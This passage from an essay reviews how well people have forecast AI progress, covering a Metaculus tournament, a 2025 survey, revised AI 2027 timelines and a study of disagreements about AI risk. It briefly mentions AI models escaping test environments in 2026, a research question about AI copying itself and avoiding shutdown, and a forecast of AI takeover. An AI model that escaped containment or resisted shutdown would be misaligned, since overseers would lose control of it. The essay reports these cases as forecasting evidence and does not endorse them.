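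The other was a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. Open Philanthropy paid for 111 questions about AI, and by June 2023 the answers to 69 were clear. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress in the forecasts on those 69. However, forecasters had underestimated scores on tests and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

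Prieto doubts that all of these questions measured AI progress. Those about computing power mostly concerned a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists use mainly for simulations and not for training AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend on when conference deadlines fall.

The combined forecasts were not very accurate either. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecaster who treats every answer in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, even though this tournament offered prize money. Forecasts looking about two years ahead did no worse than those looking less than one year ahead.

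Most of these 69 questions came due before ChatGPT appeared or soon afterwards, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They still show why someone who says that forecasters "underestimate AI" should specify what forecasters underestimate. Someone could have cited the questions on test scores to argue that forecasters are too cautious, or those on paper counts to argue that they are too excited.

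### Forecasts for 2025

A more recent survey asked 421 people to predict how AI would perform in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reviewed the results with the survey's organisers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest, the website that ran it, so the results reflect the forecasts of one worried group rather than those of AI researchers in general.

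| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
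| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters expected rapid progress, but their forecasts were still too low for hacking, computer tasks and revenue, and too high for software repairs and public concern. The starting figure in the revenue question left out several months of growth, but correcting it to $6.4 billion and tripling it still gives only $19.2 billion.

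The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly because forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model erred in opposite directions. The announcement came while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was some 30% below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it.

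About a third of the respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of these ranges would contain it. On average over the seven questions, 77% did, which is good, but the share was 87% for software repairs and only 58% for revenue.

People who expected machines to outdo humans by 2030 were no more accurate about the tests of AI research skills than people who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not show who was right about the more important one.

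In three other questions, which were more closely related to harm, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting on their own, and OpenAI raised both ratings. It also raised the rating for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. Many had thought AI could not give much useful help to people with little training. OpenAI issues these ratings itself, and they describe what a model could help someone do, not damage anyone has done.

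In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their "AI 2027" scenario with events and found that the measurable trends had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. By July they had more data and raised the figure to about 75%. They had expected AI to solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded their forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published them in a spreadsheet so that others could check the grades.

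### Forecasts that events overtook in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new predictions every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. One question used a measure from METR, a group that tests AI models. The measure is the length, in hours of human work, of the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

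In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous eighteen months with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd also reports his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but the score reached 94% in September 2026.

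The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee this kind of progress, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

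Company leaders were the main people who expected too much, and Todd thinks they were only slightly early. He says anyone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. At least for recent progress, this counts against the argument made during the Coxon dispute that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable forecasters. But Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his review doesn't give a success rate for any of these groups.

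Todd also reports that most forecasters, including himself, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and that there has been none. Sceptics can fairly cite this. A forecaster could have been far too cautious about AI's capabilities and still have been right about the economy.

### Revised forecasts are not scored forecasts

Moving a forecast date shows only that the forecaster's belief has changed. Nobody can score the old date or the new one until the event happens or the date passes. Many people have changed their forecasts this year, and supporters of either side can present a change as if it had tested the forecast.

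The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to write code without human help in the early 2030s, and superintelligence around 2034. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in the spring, moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident.

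Three months later they made a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and had guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

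They admit that this surprised them. Even the fastest of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. This is close to a failed prediction but not quite one, because the 1.7 figure is an estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised if total progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old speed.

The new dates depend partly on the August model, which had given the estimated speed-up less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of that model that matched the speed-up, and the median date in those runs was February 2027. Because such runs are unusual, a forecaster has less reason to trust what they show happening next. Lifland and colleagues do not yet know why their model was wrong. They also tried simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, which gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. These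 results make an early date more credible, but several of the methods use figures from the same company.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's estimate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. If November 2027 passes without a takeover, someone will surely list this as a failed prediction, although Christiano described a risk, not a certainty. Mowshowitz also found many people who were not convinced by the estimate.

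The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress than the AI Futures Project. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists, and if that happens, expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The panel's definition is strict, requiring the AI to beat a strong professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The panel also answered six months before METR's estimate. But its forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's test was nearly out of date within three weeks, which gives some reason to suspect that its longer-range forecasts are also too slow.

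### From faster progress to harm

Forecasters have clearly underestimated several kinds of AI progress, and people who worry about AI often treat this as evidence of danger. If superintelligence is dangerous unless researchers solve alignment first, its earlier arrival does add to the danger by leaving them less time. But underestimating how soon AI would win a mathematics medal doesn't show that a forecaster is also wrong about whether AI will try to kill people.

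Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the same panel's experts and superforecasters came to expect a larger effect from AI by 2040. Most of them also expect AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be good, including 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters. People who accept the same measurements of AI's abilities still disagree about what would follow, so METR (2025) ran a pilot survey asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would happen to society if AI research accelerated.

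The most thorough study of this disagreement is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for *cruxes*. These were questions, usually ones that would be settled by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The participants were chosen because they disagreed, so their forecasts do not show what experts in general believe.

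The median worried participant initially gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end of the project, this median had fallen to 20%, while the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups stayed far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

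OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, so the worried group was becoming less worried while AI was progressing quickly. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to the danger. An advance can therefore bring the technology closer and also make people more likely to guard against it.

The best crux found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce a typical gap between a worried participant and a sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Progress in many AI abilities, which takes up much of the public argument, was not a strong crux.

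Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a question that would be useful to one person. The person puts the risk at 25% and thinks the question has a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would cut the estimate to 6.2%. The other answer would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, must equal the current estimate of 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), because someone who expects to become less worried should lower their estimate now.

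This arithmetic helps to explain why the groups could not find a question that would narrow the gap between them. Suppose both sides give a finding a 50% chance. A worried person at 25% would move to 35% if it came true and 15% if it didn't, and a sceptic at 1% would move to 1.8% or 0.2%. The gap would become 33.2 or 14.8 points, which average 24, the same as the gap they started with. We can expect a question to narrow the gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is. But in the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had often agreed about the near future of AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes much more agreement about nearer-term outcomes than about the risks.

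Both groups in the 2023 study thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking, but they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Neither starting point is a prediction that anyone can score by 2030.

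The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views more than arguments would. The models' escapes from test environments in 2026 are more relevant to those views than any mathematics score. But an AI that can escape a test environment is still a long way from one that can survive on its own and resist attempts to turn it off.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, such as the death of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Some sceptics also considered their low estimates for this century alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". This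 holds for any precaution whose burden is less than 1% of the loss it would prevent. If the burden is greater, as it might be for a long halt to AI research, the difference between 1% and 25% could decide whether the precaution is worth taking.
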